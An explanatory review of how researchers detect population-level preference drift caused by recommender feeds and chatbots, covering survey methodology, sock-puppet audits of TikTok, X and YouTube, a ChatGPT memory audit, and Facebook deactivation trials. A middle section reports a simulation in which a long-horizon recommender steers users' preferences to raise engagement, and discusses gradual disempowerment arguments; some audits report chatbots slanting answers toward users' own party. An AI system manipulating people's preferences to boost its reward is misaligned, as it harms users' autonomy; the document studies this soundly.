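# Detecting population-level preference drift caused by AI systems

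## What preference drift is and what it takes to detect it

Preference drift is a lasting, directional change in what people want. It is population-level when the distribution of preferences shifts across a whole group, such as a country or an age group. Researchers who look for drift caused by AI consider two kinds of system, recommender systems and chatbots. Recommender systems select and order the posts, videos and products that each user sees, usually by learning from what the user did before. Chatbots write answers to whatever people ask, including questions about how to live and whom to vote for. Contact with content from either source counts as AI exposure, whether or not the person sought it out.

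The definition excludes short-term fluctuation, such as craving crisps at midnight and porridge at eight. It also excludes learning that changes a choice but not the preference behind it. Someone who drops a car brand after reading about its faulty brakes may still want what she wanted before, which is a safe car. "Drift" is a neutral word, since parents and novels also change what people want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposed a research field named Preference Science and distinguished preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. A study that detects drift shows that preferences changed, and may show why, but it doesn't establish whether the change is objectionable.

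### Preferences, attitudes and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. For example, a voter may prefer shorter hospital queues to a tax cut. An attitude evaluates one thing by itself, as when the same voter rates her warmth toward public hospitals at 80 out of 100. A belief concerns a matter of fact and can be wrong, such as a belief that queues grew last year.

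Surveys usually measure attitudes, such as how far people agree with a statement or how warmly they feel towards a party. They less often ask questions that force a trade-off, which measure preferences more directly. Researchers therefore infer most preference drift from changes in attitudes. This inference is weakest for questions about policy, because people can change their answers when their beliefs about the facts change. For example, a voter who opposed a tax cut because of long queues for public services might favour it after reading that the queues have vanished, even though she still wants the same things. A study can guard against this by testing factual knowledge alongside opinion, or by asking about ends as well as means.

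The kind of preference that has changed also matters. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve some further end, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A week on a new feed could plausibly alter short-term wants. Evidence of changed tastes in snacks or songs does little to support the much stronger claim that people's values have changed.

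Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that the preferences people express depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and on the wording and order of the questions. This is mostly not a problem when comparing two groups who fill in the same questionnaire in the same week, because the distortion affects both. But a comparison between 2015 and 2025 may be misleading if somebody reworded the question in between. Using click data instead does not easily solve the problem. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural records obscure people's longer-term values, and that researchers need to ask for reflective preferences directly.

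### Effects, and how small an effect a study can find

The effect of AI exposure on preferences is the difference between what people want now and what the same people would have wanted without it. What they would have wanted is called the counterfactual, and it can't be observed. Suppose 40% of a country wants a four-day week before chatbots arrive and 46% wants one five years later. If support would have reached 45% without chatbots, they raised it by one percentage point. If it would have reached 50%, they lowered it by four points, even though support rose over the five years.

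The second case is a real possibility. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a study of how aligned systems and whole populations interact, describes the risk that assistants built around a fixed set of values, or around a user's current preferences, may keep people attached to older values and slow changes that society would otherwise undergo. Measured preferences could then stay stable even though the assistants were having a large effect.

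Random assignment is the most reliable way to estimate a counterfactual. Researchers let chance decide who receives the exposure. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, news diet and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference beyond what chance would produce is therefore an effect of the exposure. The unexposed group shows what the exposed group would have been like without the exposure, but only under the conditions of the trial, in which both groups still live among other people who use feeds.

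Studies use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If warmth towards a party has an SD of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a rise of 2.5 points is an effect of 0.1 SD. Effects this small can still matter across a population. If opinions follow a bell curve and half the population sits above some threshold, an upward shift of 0.05 SD raises that share to about 52%, which is enough to decide a close referendum.

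People do not always do what a trial asks of them. Suppose researchers pay 1,000 people to leave a platform and 200 of them return. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between all 1,000, including those 200, and the control group. If leaving shifts those who comply by 0.10 SD and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.08 SD. Dropping the 200 would give a larger estimate, but the comparison would be worse because people who can't stay away probably differ from people who can, and the groups being compared would no longer be randomly assigned.

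The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For two equal groups of *n* people each, and the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance, it is roughly

2.8 × √(2/*n*) SD.

The smallest detectable effect is 0.125 SD with 1,000 people per group and 0.04 SD with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many people. Asking the same people the same question before the trial also reduces it. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the detectable effect falls by 40%, to 0.075 SD with 1,000 per group. A trial of that size would still usually miss the 0.05 SD shift that swung the referendum above. A study can therefore find no effect when there is one, and its smallest detectable effect determines how large an effect it is likely to miss.

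### Individuals can move while the population stays put

Suppose four people rate from 0 to 10 how much they want a career over free time, before a new feed arrives and again a year later.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 8 | 6 |

Everyone has moved, by three points on average, and Ana has changed a great deal. But the population still has one person at each of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a survey that reports only totals would show no change.

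If all four keep their old scores, the distribution stays the same. So when the distribution shifts in a fixed group, some members must have changed. But we can't infer from a steady distribution how much individual members moved. The population of a real country isn't fixed, because older people die and younger ones enter. This cohort replacement can shift the distribution even if no individual changes.

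Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, worked out how far the two levels can come apart. In their model a user's next opinion is a weighted mix of three things:

next opinion = α × first opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation.

In the simplest version, each user repeatedly receives one randomly drawn recommendation. Lanzetti and colleagues let the recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' first opinions. As α shrinks towards zero, first opinions lose their influence and each user's opinion ends up matching the recommendation. The typical (root-mean-square) move is then about 1.4 SD, yet the distribution of opinion ends exactly where it began. If first opinions keep some influence, a survey can detect a change. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.7, the formula gives a typical move of 0.94 SD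 and an unchanged average, but the spread of opinion narrows by a quarter. These results come from equations in which users never talk to each other, but they show that a survey that draws a fresh sample each year can miss large changes that a panel, which returns to the same people, would catch.

Preferences can also spread out without changing the average. If the four people had gone from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 1, 3, 7 and 9, the mean would still be 5. A search for population-level change therefore has to look at the whole distribution as well as its centre.

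### Why drift would matter, and why anyone expects it

Much of the concern about preference drift comes from a political argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. AI could erode both without a sudden takeover. Culture complicates this because it shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and the paper warns that the whole process may subvert the usual mechanisms of course correction. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a cultural shift driven by AI would look, from the inside, like a change in what people want, so they might never feel the loss that leads them to vote against it or boycott it. These are arguments rather than measurements,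 and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The claim about wants seems to depend less on that assumption, since feeds and chatbots already reach very large numbers of people. If the claim is right, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing has changed, and detecting drift requires measuring the wants themselves. The cultural indicators suggested in *Gradual Disempowerment*, such as the share of popular content created mainly by humans, would track exposure but not wants.

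There is also a theoretical reason to expect recommenders to shift people's preferences. A recommender rewarded for engagement does better with users who are easy to satisfy and whose choices it can predict. If it optimises over a long horizon, it can gain by moving users towards such preferences, even if nobody intended this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this mechanism in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their artificial users started with similar preferences, but would choose less randomly if their preferences moved to certain other regions of the preference space. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a long-run reward) drove users into one such region and collected 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender that pursued only immediate engagement. Judged by users'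 initial preferences, however, the long-horizon system's content scored lower, at −0.08 against 1.99. It also scored lower, at −1.09 against 2.01, when judged by the preferences users would have developed under a recommender that picks at random. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, but by less. These results are a reason to look for drift but little evidence of how much there is, because the users were simulated and the set-up was chosen so that the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this occurs in practice.

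### What a full demonstration needs

To show that AI exposure has caused population-level preference drift, researchers have to establish five things, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. **The system pushes in some direction.** Audits address this. Researchers run artificial accounts and record what a feed shows them, or put the same questions to a chatbot many times and look for a consistent lean.
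2. **Exposed people change.** This calls for randomised trials, which might pay some users to leave a platform, alter some users' feeds, or assign some people to talk with a chatbot.
3. **The change lasts.** Researchers have to return to the same people, both after the exposure ends and during long exposure, since small effects may build up too slowly for a short trial to register.
4. **It adds up across people.** Trials that assign whole communities or networks help here, as do natural experiments, which exploit differences in exposure that researchers did not create, such as a platform's staggered launch. An individual trial measures the effect of a person's own exposure, which can differ from the total effect of everyone being exposed at once.
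5. **Other causes do not explain it.** Randomisation settles this inside a trial. For a whole population the evidence has to come from measurements that predate the exposure, from comparison groups, and from long-running panel surveys that can separate individual change from cohort replacement and from trends already under way.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with three commercial language models shifted users' value priorities in the same direction, towards personal focus. The shared direction matters for the fourth link in the chain, because switching between rival products would not cancel out the shift. The shift apparently did not depend on open advice, since the study used a "thinking-partner" prompt that ruled out recommending options or naming values and left decisions to the participant. But the shift was temporary, and a single-session study cannot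 show whether regular use would sustain it. If the shift fades between conversations, it is a fluctuation and does not meet the third link. If people talk to a chatbot every day and each conversation renews the shift before it fades, their priorities could stay displaced for as long as the habit lasts.

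## Audits of what feeds and chatbots show people

Audits test the first claim needed to demonstrate drift, that the system pushes in some direction. Audits of feeds usually use sock puppets, which are artificial accounts that software operates as though a person were using them. Real users differ in many ways, and what they see today depends partly on what they clicked last month. Researchers control what each sock puppet has watched, so they can give two accounts the same age, phone and habits and vary only their politics.

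### How a sock-puppet audit works

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe a labor-intensive 27-week audit of TikTok. Each week they set up 21 new accounts, with common American names and ages between 22 and 24, on 21 Android phones. TikTok uses a phone's GPS signal and internet address to locate the user, so the researchers faked both to make each phone appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia.

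Each account meant to look Democratic or Republican then watched up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from channels that supported that party. The researchers had paired Democratic channels with Republican channels of similar popularity, so that the accounts would differ as little as possible except in the politics of what they had watched. Three accounts a week, all placed in Georgia, skipped this stage to show what TikTok recommends to someone with no known politics.

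*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), a smaller audit with 25 accounts, checked whether training the accounts had worked, since training can fail unnoticed. After training, the researchers collected about 60 recommended videos per account and looked at whether they leaned the intended way. Without such a check, two similar feeds are hard to interpret, because the platform may treat both parties' supporters the same or may never have detected that the accounts had different politics.

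After a day's pause, the accounts in the large TikTok audit watched ten videos an hour for six days on the "For You" page, where TikTok's algorithm picks nearly everything. The slow pace was meant to keep TikTok from spotting them as bots, but it didn't always work. The Texas phones also lost their internet connection for part of the summer. The researchers had announced in advance that they would keep runs in which the accounts had watched at least 500 recommended videos, but they lowered the minimum to 150, which left 323 of the 567 runs.

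The last step is to label the content. These runs produced 284,093 recommendations, too many to label by hand. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label the video transcripts, combining the models' votes on whether each video was political and which party it praised or attacked. Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts to check the models. However, only 23% of the distinct videos had a transcript, and transcripts miss political points made through images or music.

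### What TikTok and X recommended around the 2024 election

Republican-trained TikTok accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than Democratic-trained accounts did. The Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it hostile. They received attacks on Democrats at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican-trained accounts received attacks on Republicans at a rate of 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

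A skew like this could arise without anyone at TikTok favouring a party. If Republican videos drew more likes and comments, a feed that follows engagement would recommend them more often. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of a feed driven only by public engagement figures, and the observed skew was substantially larger than the models predicted. TikTok also has unpublished signals, such as how long people linger on a video. But for engagement to explain the whole skew, the engagement gap between Republican and Democratic videos would have to be 9.4 times as large as the one in the public figures, which is unlikely but possible.

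The training channels are a more difficult problem because they differed in type of creator as well as in party. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels were more often run by independent creators. Part of the gap between the two groups of accounts may reflect that difference.

Over the 27 weeks, both groups' feeds also came to match the accounts' training more closely. Each account existed for only one week, so the trend cannot be explained by a feed gradually adapting to one user. TikTok may have changed its recommendations, or creators may have posted more partisan videos as the election approached. The training may have changed too, since every new account watched the channels' most recent posts.

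Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran a six-week audit of X in October and November 2024 with 120 accounts and collected 9.79 million posts. They set each account's political identity by choosing whom it followed. Thirty followed left-leaning media and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning media and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. The accounts never clicked, liked or replied, which kept them comparable, but the audit therefore cannot show how a feed changes as someone responds to it.

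More than half of what the partisan and balanced accounts saw came from people they did not follow, and Ye and colleagues concentrated on these recommendations. To say that a feed amplifies somebody, researchers need a normal level to compare with. For posts from accounts that a user follows, they can use a feed in order of time. No such feed exists for posts from strangers, so the audit used the balanced accounts instead. For each person whose posts appeared, the researchers counted appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight for those near the top of the feed, and calculated

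amplification = (count in partisan feeds + 1) / (count in balanced feeds + 1) − 1.

A commentator with a weighted count of 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds has an amplification of (2 + 1)/(1 + 1) − 1, or 50%. Adding 1 to each count keeps the formula usable for people who never appear in balanced feeds. Among the most-recommended people, those the feed amplified had an average amplification of 37% in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones, and most of them shared the account's politics. Left-leaning accounts saw less of Elon Musk, X's owner, than balanced accounts did.

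The accounts that followed nobody showed a different pattern. Among the 20 people X recommended to them most, right-leaning figures made up 30.16% of exposure and left-leaning figures 12.92%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, with shares of 31.39% and 20.83%. Right-leaning figures may have been more popular or more active on X that autumn, so it's hard to say how large the gap should have been.

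If these two patterns on X changed anyone's mind, they would affect a population differently. A feed that shows people more of their own side would tend to push the two sides apart, perhaps without changing the average opinion. A feed that leans one way by default would push newcomers in that direction and could shift the average.

### Two audits of YouTube

For YouTube, researchers have argued over what to compare the recommendations with. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five groups that ran from very left to very right. To place a video on this scale, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known figures of the left (L) and of the right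 (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L).

A video whose sharers follow 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing figures scores +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The top homepage recommendation usually matched the puppet's training. It was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets and very left 58.0% of the time for very-left puppets. However, about 16% of top recommendations to very-left puppets leaned right, and about 8% of those to very-right puppets leaned left.

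To test whether recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme videos, each puppet then played whatever YouTube put "up next", for 20 videos in a row. The average slant barely moved, from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. But very-right puppets encountered 37% more very-right videos at the end than at the start. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video. Although that share is small, 36.1% of the puppets came across at least one such recommendation.

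The preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), described the recommendations as increasingly radical. The published article describes the change in slant as too small to matter much for democracy, which is a weaker claim than the preprint's.

These percentages don't separate YouTube's effect from what people would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed their study to separate the two. They selected the viewing histories of 125 people from 15 months of real desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans. Of the 125, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 had a far-right news diet.

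For each history they ran four bots, logged in to accounts of their own. All four watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, which gave YouTube the same information about each. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three ignored the person and followed a rule. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Subtraction gives the estimate:

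user's contribution = partisanship of real viewing − partisanship of rule-following viewing.

The result was positive for all three rules, which means the bots that left the choice to YouTube watched less partisan material than the people whose histories they had copied. It would have been negative if YouTube were pulling people towards the extremes. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and larger for those whose viewing was more partisan.

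In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos later.

The two audits contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different reference points. Haroon and colleagues compared recommendations with a balanced or neutral feed, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with the person's own viewing. Suppose a man's news viewing is 90% far right, and YouTube's recommendations to someone with his history are 65% far right. Those recommendations are heavily slanted compared with a balanced feed, but moderating compared with what he would have chosen. The larger audit contains a sign of the same moderation.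 The line relating the slant of homepage recommendations to the slant of the training videos had a slope of 0.58 for the top recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight. A slope of 1 would have meant the recommendations were as partisan as the training videos.

The set-ups also differed. The 100,000 puppets were logged out because creating that many accounts was infeasible, so YouTube could recognise them only through cookies. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in tests that recommendations match viewing history differently for logged-out browsers than for logged-in accounts. They also copied real viewing patterns, whereas the puppets in the larger audit watched only one kind of political video. But Hosseinmardi's team compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and gave every video on a channel the same partisan score. These differences may not explain all of the disagreement.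 Recommendations can become more moderate on average while still including a few conspiracy channels, and those channels would hardly affect a measure of average partisanship.

Audits disagree even on which way YouTube's recommendations lean. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, since puppets trained on an even mix of very-left and very-right videos got recommendations that leaned heavily right. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the opposite conclusion using 360 bots with newly created accounts. That audit sorted its bots into different political groups and gave each bot an account, and either choice could have affected the result.

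The counterfactual-bot method has a further limitation for studying preference drift. It treats a person's recorded viewing as an expression of her own preferences, but she built up that record on YouTube, with recommendations beside every video. If years of recommendations gave her a taste for far-right videos, the method counts that taste as her own. It can show that YouTube currently recommends milder videos than she picks, but it cannot show how she came to pick them.

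### Auditing a chatbot through its users' accounts

Auditors can cheaply put the same questions to a chatbot many times through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send them straight to the model. This method is easy to repeat and keeps conditions constant. But in the consumer product, the company adds standing instructions, filters for harmful requests, tools such as web search and, increasingly, a memory of what each user has said before. An audit through the API can miss much of this, so it may report a lean that few users encounter or overlook one that many do.

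Memory matters most here because it gives different users different answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) investigated how ChatGPT's answers vary with the political orientation it infers, and what the memory and custom-instruction features contribute. In the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect in real people's accounts and reported preliminary results in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

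The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey, and the researchers never passed the answers to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same election questions from each participant's own account. The questions included where the candidates stood, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom to vote for, given what the voter cared about. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

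The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice. The difference between two answers with memory off shows how much its slant varies by chance. Any extra difference between an answer with memory and one without is an effect of personalization. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not given the memory setting that produced each answer.

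ChatGPT's answers with memory on differed from its answers with memory off by 0.12 SD more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party on average. The judges found an outright recommendation of how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. The slant came from what the answers emphasized, while their sources and tone were much the same.

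The SD here measures the spread of ChatGPT's answers, while the effects in the previous section were in SDs of people's opinions. A difference of 0.10 SD is a little under a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale, and it doesn't mean that users' opinions moved at all. Someone reading one answer would be unlikely to notice the slant, but someone who asks about politics every week might receive it many times.

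An auditor who averages over all users could also miss a chatbot's slant towards each user's own party, because the answers given to Democrats and Republicans would move in opposite directions. Testing a single account with no history could miss it too. If such answers changed users' preferences, the likely sign would be a wider spread of opinion, as on X.

CITP says these numbers may change as the researchers refine the method and the data. The evidence for a shift towards the user's own party is weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001). Turning memory off may not remove all personalization, since a chatbot can often still see a user's full name and approximate location. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, so the audit does not measure how often people ask ChatGPT such things. In surveys that CITP cites, 8% to 40% of US adults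 said they had used AI for election information, depending on the wording. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying how answers vary by user thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

### Keeping a record of the answers

CITP's audit covered one product over four days. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that one-off audits are not enough for chatbots. Companies change their models and instructions, sometimes without saying so, and the answers often disappear once a user closes the page. Researchers can't find out now how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then.

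Regular records of chatbots' answers matter for later studies of effects. Suppose a survey in 2030 finds that heavy chatbot users turned against rent control during 2027. Researchers would want to check whether chatbots began to describe rent control less favourably shortly before that. They can compare the dates if somebody has put the same questions to the chatbots every week since 2026. They can't recover the earlier answers by asking the 2030 models, which are different systems.

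Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a monitoring system that sends chatbot models consistent queries about hundreds of social topics every week. In August 2025, it detected what may have been a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to answer questions related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature debated a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI changed a policy in response to events, but audits in July and December would have missed the brief rise in abortion refusals.

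Other records cover shorter periods. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers 12 models, which researchers questioned almost daily from July to November 2024. They used more than 12,000 prompts and collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an account of the project from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Haroon and colleagues built a website that publishes YouTube's daily recommendations to left, moderate and right sock puppets.

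Regular monitoring is expensive, since the number of queries multiplies with every added topic, language, country and product. Personalization makes it harder still, because an archive of answers to a blank account would show changes in a chatbot's general behaviour but not the answers that particular people saw. CITP's method could supply some of those answers if researchers repeated it with the same volunteers every few months, although the volunteers would have to remain willing to share answers from their own accounts.

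Even a complete archive would record only what people were shown. The puppets in these audits have no preferences to change, and the CITP results cover ChatGPT's answers, not the participants' views afterwards. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyse attitudes, as do Ibrahim and colleagues for their TikTok audit. People may skip a slanted video, disbelieve it or already agree with it.

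*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that used YouTube videos and measured participants' attitudes. Participants watched or skipped an opening video, then chose each next video from four options, up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four options usually shared the perspective of the video they had just watched, while for others the options were evenly split. The slanted options had limited effects on polarization, but participants saw at most five videos in a single session, far fewer than a regular user sees over time.

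## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to close their accounts for some weeks and compare them with users who keep theirs. If the platform was shifting what people want, the two groups' preferences should diverge, although a few weeks away may not undo years of exposure.

### How a deactivation experiment works

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports two concurrent trials run before the US presidential election in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta put invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users, and 673,388 clicked. The researchers asked them whether they would leave Facebook for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. Other trials can instead ask each person to name the lowest sum they would accept.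 The Facebook sample consisted of the 19,857 people who were willing to leave, finished the first survey and used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. The Instagram sample had 15,585 people. The Facebook sample excludes people who would have left only for a much larger sum, such as $1,000, and they may be the users whom Facebook affects most.

The researchers asked participants about payment before assigning them to groups, so both groups consisted of people willing to leave. They then randomly assigned 27% to leave for six weeks and the other 73% to leave for one week as the control group. Because both groups went through the same procedure, they were less likely to drop out at different rates or to guess what answers the researchers hoped for. However, this design means the trial measures only the effect of staying away for the five weeks after the control group returned.

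Meta closed the accounts, though people could log in again at any time and forfeit the money. Its records show that about 90% of participants used the platform on a given day before the trial. During the five weeks, 15 to 20% of the group that was paid to stay away did so, a fall of about 83% relative to the control group. Allcott and colleagues then estimated what complete absence would do. Leaving aside their statistical controls, the calculation is

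effect of leaving = intention-to-treat effect / share of use that the payment removed.

If the groups as assigned differ by 0.05 SD and the payment cut use by 83%, the effect of leaving is 0.05 / 0.83, or 0.06 SD. The 2020 results below are all estimates of the effect of leaving, and they apply to people who stayed away because they were offered $150. About 90% of each Facebook group completed the survey after the election.

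Researchers without a platform's records find it harder to check who has left. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help*, offered French users €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. Staff at the polling company Ipsos checked the accounts and reminded people who had returned, but did not record how many there were. Midway through, only 35 to 38% of those assigned to leave said they had not looked at their feed. Some may have thought the question was about their usual habits.

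### What disappears with the account

People who deactivate Facebook lose the ranked feed, their friends' posts, the advertising and a way of filling spare minutes all at once. A deactivation experiment measures the combined effect of these losses and can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. If participants became less hostile to the other party, the reason might be that they no longer saw campaign adverts, or that they no longer saw relatives' political posts, which would have annoyed them in any order. A result of zero is also ambiguous, because a feed that raises hostility and friends who lower it could cancel out. Participants in the 2020 trials did keep access to Messenger and WhatsApp.

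The results also depend on what people do instead. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent roughly 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and 1 more on news apps, which replaced about a quarter of the Facebook time. People who left Instagram moved more than half of their time there to other apps. Many of these substitutes also have recommender feeds, so the trials reduced AI exposure by less than the drop in Facebook or Instagram use.

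### Polarization fell in 2018 but hardly moved in 2020

An earlier US trial found that leaving Facebook clearly reduced polarization on political issues. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone, saw more of their friends and families, and knew less about the news. Supporters of the two parties moved 0.10 SD closer together on the issues. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

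In 2020, leaving Facebook or Instagram had close to zero effect on issue polarization, and the data ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram, but neither result passed the threshold Allcott and colleagues had set in advance.

The two trials' results on feelings towards the parties are compatible, because the 95% confidence interval for Facebook in 2020 runs from −0.062 to 0, which just includes the 2018 estimate. Their results conflict on issues, where the 2018 estimate lies well outside the 2020 range.

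A lack of statistical power in 2020 can't explain this gap. The width of that interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.044 SD at the 5% threshold, so a fall of 0.10 SD would have been hard to miss. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) found small improvements in mood in the same trials, of 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The length of the absence can't explain the gap either, since the longer trial found a smaller effect. Chance may account for some of it, because only 2,897 people were randomised in 2018 and significant results from smaller trials tend to be overestimates.

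Gentzkow, who worked on both trials, favours another explanation. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, he suggests that a presidential campaign makes people so aware of politics that Facebook has little to add, but that Facebook may influence them more in a quieter election. Two other trials fit this idea, because they also took place during presidential elections and found no significant effect on polarization. One is the French trial, and the other is a 2022 Brazilian experiment in which participants cut back on multimedia content on WhatsApp, which the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics lists as *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025). The Brazilian participants remembered fewer of the false rumours going round but were no better at telling true from false.

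Neither trial is a strong test of the explanation. The French trial could detect a difference as small as 0.14 SD between the groups as assigned. If only about 36% left, the effect on those people would have had to be nearly 0.4 SD to be detected. The 36% figure is pessimistic, since over 70% said they looked at Facebook no more than once a day. The Brazilian trial concerned a messaging app. Testing the explanation would also require a matching trial in a quieter election, and neither country had one.

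The choice of questions could also matter. The 2020 index covered eight prominent issues, including masks, policing and immigration, and Allcott and colleagues say that a different set might have given a different result. Affective polarization offers a partial check because it doesn't depend on a list of issues. If the campaign had overwhelmed Facebook's influence, the effect on affective polarization should have shrunk too. It fell from 0.06 to 0.031 SD, but the 2018 estimate is too imprecise to show that the difference is real.

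The control groups differed too. In 2018 the control group used Facebook as normal, while in 2020 it took a week off first. If that week changed people's views and the change lasted, it would not have shown up in the later comparison. This could hide part of an effect, but it probably can't explain the whole difference unless nearly all the change happens in the first week.

Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to research that Allcott and colleagues cite. A fall of 0.031 SD would be about 4% of the growth up to 2020, which makes Facebook look like a minor cause. It would also undo about 18 months of growth in five weeks, which seems large. The more informative comparison depends on whether the effect would keep growing with a longer absence, which these trials don't show.

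### Votes, participation and the wish to use Facebook

Near-zero effects on polarization don't rule out population-level drift, because polarization is only the gap between the two sides. If Facebook pulled Democrats and Republicans equally far to the right, that gap wouldn't change, but the average opinion in the country would.

There are hints of such a movement in the 2020 data. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and decreased it among strong Republicans, though the decrease was not significant. Allcott and colleagues note that this pattern would appear if both groups had moved towards Democratic positions.

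Votes may have moved in the same direction. The researchers scored a reported vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, as would happen if 1.3% of participants switched from Trump to Biden. The effect had a p-value of 0.015, but it missed the threshold the researchers had committed to in advance. Because a trial that tests many outcomes will find some "effects" by luck, they required an adjusted measure, Q, to be below 0.05, and it was 0.076.

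Another reason for doubt is that people's opinion of Trump hardly changed. It fell by 0.013 SD, which would predict a drop of only about 0.008 in the vote score, based on the relationship between opinion and votes in the control group. However, dropout is unlikely to explain the result, since the estimate stayed below zero under worst-case assumptions about who left the study. According to SIEPR, Gentzkow thinks the finding should be treated with caution but would matter in a close election if it were real.

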